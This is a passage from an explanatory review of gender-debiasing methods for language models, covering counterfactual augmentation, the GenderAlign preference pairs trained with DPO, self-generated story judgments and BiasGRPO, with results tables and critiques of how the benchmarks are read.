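Görge and colleagues conclude that the swaps helped with male-stereotyped jobs and overcorrected for the others. But the last column shows that occupation had much less influence on gender than after training on unchanged text, and the same was true of both smaller models. The swaps therefore weakened the stereotype, but they also made the model mention women more often in general. The CrowS-Pairs results did not reflect the weaker stereotype. Two-sided CDA might have avoided the general shift towards women, since it would have balanced the occupations without favoring either gender.

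### Generated dialogues with a better and a worse answer

A corpus of separate sentences is poorly suited to training an assistant that answers questions. Developers often train assistants on preference pairs, in which each question has a chosen answer and a rejected one. In *GenderAlign*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) generated about 8,000 such pairs on gender.

The preference dataset draws on 3,843 biased sentences from existing datasets and 404 passages from books about gender. For each, GPT-3.5 wrote a question on the topic and an unbiased answer, which became the chosen answer. A seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model without preference training wrote the rejected answer. Three people checked the results and judged 99.7 per cent of the chosen answers free of gender bias. But only 50.4 per cent of the rejected answers were biased, and the rest were just of lower quality.

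The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the difference between the two answers:

L = −log σ(β × [log(p(c) / p₀(c)) − log(p(r) / p₀(r))])

Here c is the chosen answer, r is the rejected one, p is the probability under the model in training and p₀ is the probability under the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in p. At the start, p equals p₀ and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If training makes the chosen answer ten times as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable, the loss falls to about 0.49.

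The model can lower this loss by learning any consistent difference between the answers. About half of the pairs differ in quality but not in bias, so it may partly learn to write like GPT-3.5. The pairs therefore contain unwanted distribution mismatch as well as the intended bias correction.

For comparison, the team trained the same models on 45,000 examples from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people wrote the questions and chose between two machine-written answers. For the human scores in the table, evaluators gave 3 points to the least biased of three answers and 1 to the most biased. The bias score is for ambiguous BBQ questions, and lower is better.

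| Llama 2 model | Human ranking | BBQ accuracy | BBQ bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 1.58 | 27.9% | 2.2 |
| 7B, HH-RLHF | 1.91 | 33.1% | 1.3 |
| 7B, GenderAlign | 2.51 | 30.7% | 0.3 |
| 13B, before | 1.64 | 39.0% | 2.5 |
| 13B, HH-RLHF | 2.01 | 40.4% | 3.3 |
| 13B, GenderAlign | 2.35 | 39.2% | 1.7 |

The evaluators clearly preferred GenderAlign, but their 836 questions came from the same dataset as its training examples. In a fairer comparison, the team took 1,000 examples from each dataset for each of two mixes of bias types. GenderAlign still scored higher, with 2.22 against 1.30 on one mix and 1.67 against 0.81 on the other for the smaller model. Its advantage therefore doesn't depend on having more examples or a better mix of bias types.

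The BBQ scores are weaker evidence. Each question has three options, so guessing gets about 33 per cent right, and the smaller model never did better than that. A model that answers almost at random will show little bias. The larger model did slightly better than chance, and its bias fell less. Zhang and colleagues report no test of general knowledge, so the effect on other abilities is unknown.

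### Stories that expose a model's own bias

*Mitigating Gender Bias via Fostering Exploratory Thinking in LLMs* (Wei, Abdullah and Huang, 2025) took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct and trained each on text it had generated itself, which should keep the unwanted mismatch small.

The model first wrote two versions of a morally ambiguous story that differed only in the main character's gender, and a program discarded pairs whose wording differed too much. The model then judged each character. In one pair, a programmer waits for a team leader who is always late. The model called this immoral when Alex, a man, did it and moral when Ava, a woman, did. The researchers kept only the pairs with conflicting judgments. Finally, they gave the model both stories and both judgments, and it wrote a balanced judgment for each story.

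The researchers fine-tuned the models on the balanced judgments, used DPO to make them prefer these to the original ones, or did both. They also tried a form of CDA that pairs each story once with its own judgment and once with the other version's judgment.

In the table, "conflicts" are cases where the model judged men and women differently on GenMO, a separate set of 908 story pairs. The WinoBias gap is the difference in F1 between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences in which grammar alone doesn't determine whom the pronoun refers to. Lower is better for both. Overall F1 covers all the WinoBias sentences, and MMLU is the general knowledge exam.

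| Model and training | Conflicts | WinoBias gap | Overall F1 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 136 | 41.3 | 67.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama, fine-tuning | 61 | 22.6 | 73.1 | 65.2 |
| Llama, DPO | 145 | 29.6 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
| Llama, CDA | 73 | 10.7 | 68.7 | 64.9 |
| Mistral, before | 80 | 20.5 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| Mistral, fine-tuning | 71 | 8.0 | 71.1 | 56.8 |
| Mistral, DPO | 77 | 13.6 | 70.0 | 52.0 |
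| Mistral, both | 0 | 3.0 | 59.2 | 51.2 |
| Mistral, CDA | 77 | 4.6 | 57.7 | 53.6 |

Fine-tuning on balanced judgments gave the best overall result. It more than halved Llama's conflicts, nearly halved its WinoBias gap and lowered its MMLU score by only 0.6 points. CDA narrowed the gap further in both models, but it had a lower overall F1 than fine-tuning and reduced MMLU scores more. The WinoBias improvement is especially useful evidence because finding what a pronoun refers to is very different from judging a story.

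Mistral's score of zero conflicts after both kinds of training is limited evidence of improvement, because a model that gave every story the same verdict would also have no conflicts. This version of Mistral had also become worse at WinoBias and lost 7.6 points on MMLU.

On BBQ, fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy from 76.1 to 84.9 per cent, compared with 79.9 for CDA. Accuracy rose in all nine categories, although the training covered only gender. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the method reduces other biases too. But the balanced judgments may have taught the model to avoid taking sides, which is the correct response to every ambiguous BBQ question. Separate scores for ambiguous and clear questions would help show which explanation is right.

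On a validation set, bias fell as the number of story pairs grew but then rose or fluctuated, so the researchers fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 pairs and Mistral on 5,000. The results show that generated text can reduce bias in instruction-tuned models, but not that it works better than human text, because the researchers had no human-written stories for comparison.

### Training on the model's own answers

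DPO relies on fixed answers, often from another model. Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *BiasGRPO*, instead had the target model write four answers to each prompt. A separate reward model scores the answers, and training makes the better ones more probable according to

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose the four rewards are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, where a higher reward means less bias. The average is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Training therefore makes the last answer more likely, even if it is still somewhat biased.

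The dataset had about 21,000 prompts, including 8,855 that the researchers generated to extend an earlier collection. They trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model with no earlier preference training. The method reduced bias more than DPO or PPO, an older form of reinforcement learning, on all three bias benchmarks. Phi-2's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, also rose.

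This approach could avoid much of the distribution mismatch in a debiasing corpus, because the generated text supplies only the questions and the target model writes the answers. The result fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that models forget less when training stays close to their existing predictions. Reddy and colleagues instead attribute it to the model benefiting from exploring several answers, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

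The BBQ result should be read with some caution, because the reward model learned partly from BBQ sentences and the test used only ambiguous questions. The correct answer to these is always that nobody can tell, so a model that had learned to give that answer to every question would get a perfect score. The training data also included 999 similar prompts.

### What researchers have tested on newer models

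No published study seems to have tried a generated debiasing corpus on the leading models of 2026. Even BiasGRPO, from June 2026, used a model from 2023. Recent studies mostly measure the bias that remains after developers' own training, and suggest that the target of debiasing has become harder to define.

In *Social Bias or Social Desirability* (2026), instruction-tuned models were less biased on BBQ than base models, but they still showed stereotypes in all nine categories. Most of the bias appeared in ambiguous questions. In the study's factorial survey experiments, which vary several details in a short description, instruction tuning reversed some biases. If a model favors the stereotype on one test and its opposite on another, a corpus of anti-stereotyped sentences could improve the first result and worsen the second.

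*Neutrality Bites* (2026) found that in stories about animals, models left the main character's gender neutral or ambiguous in 57.2 per cent of cases, compared with 46.7 per cent for people. But most of the characters that did have a gender were male, and very few were female. Training on a debiasing corpus that favours neutral answers could therefore raise a model's BBQ score while leaving female characters almost absent from its stories.
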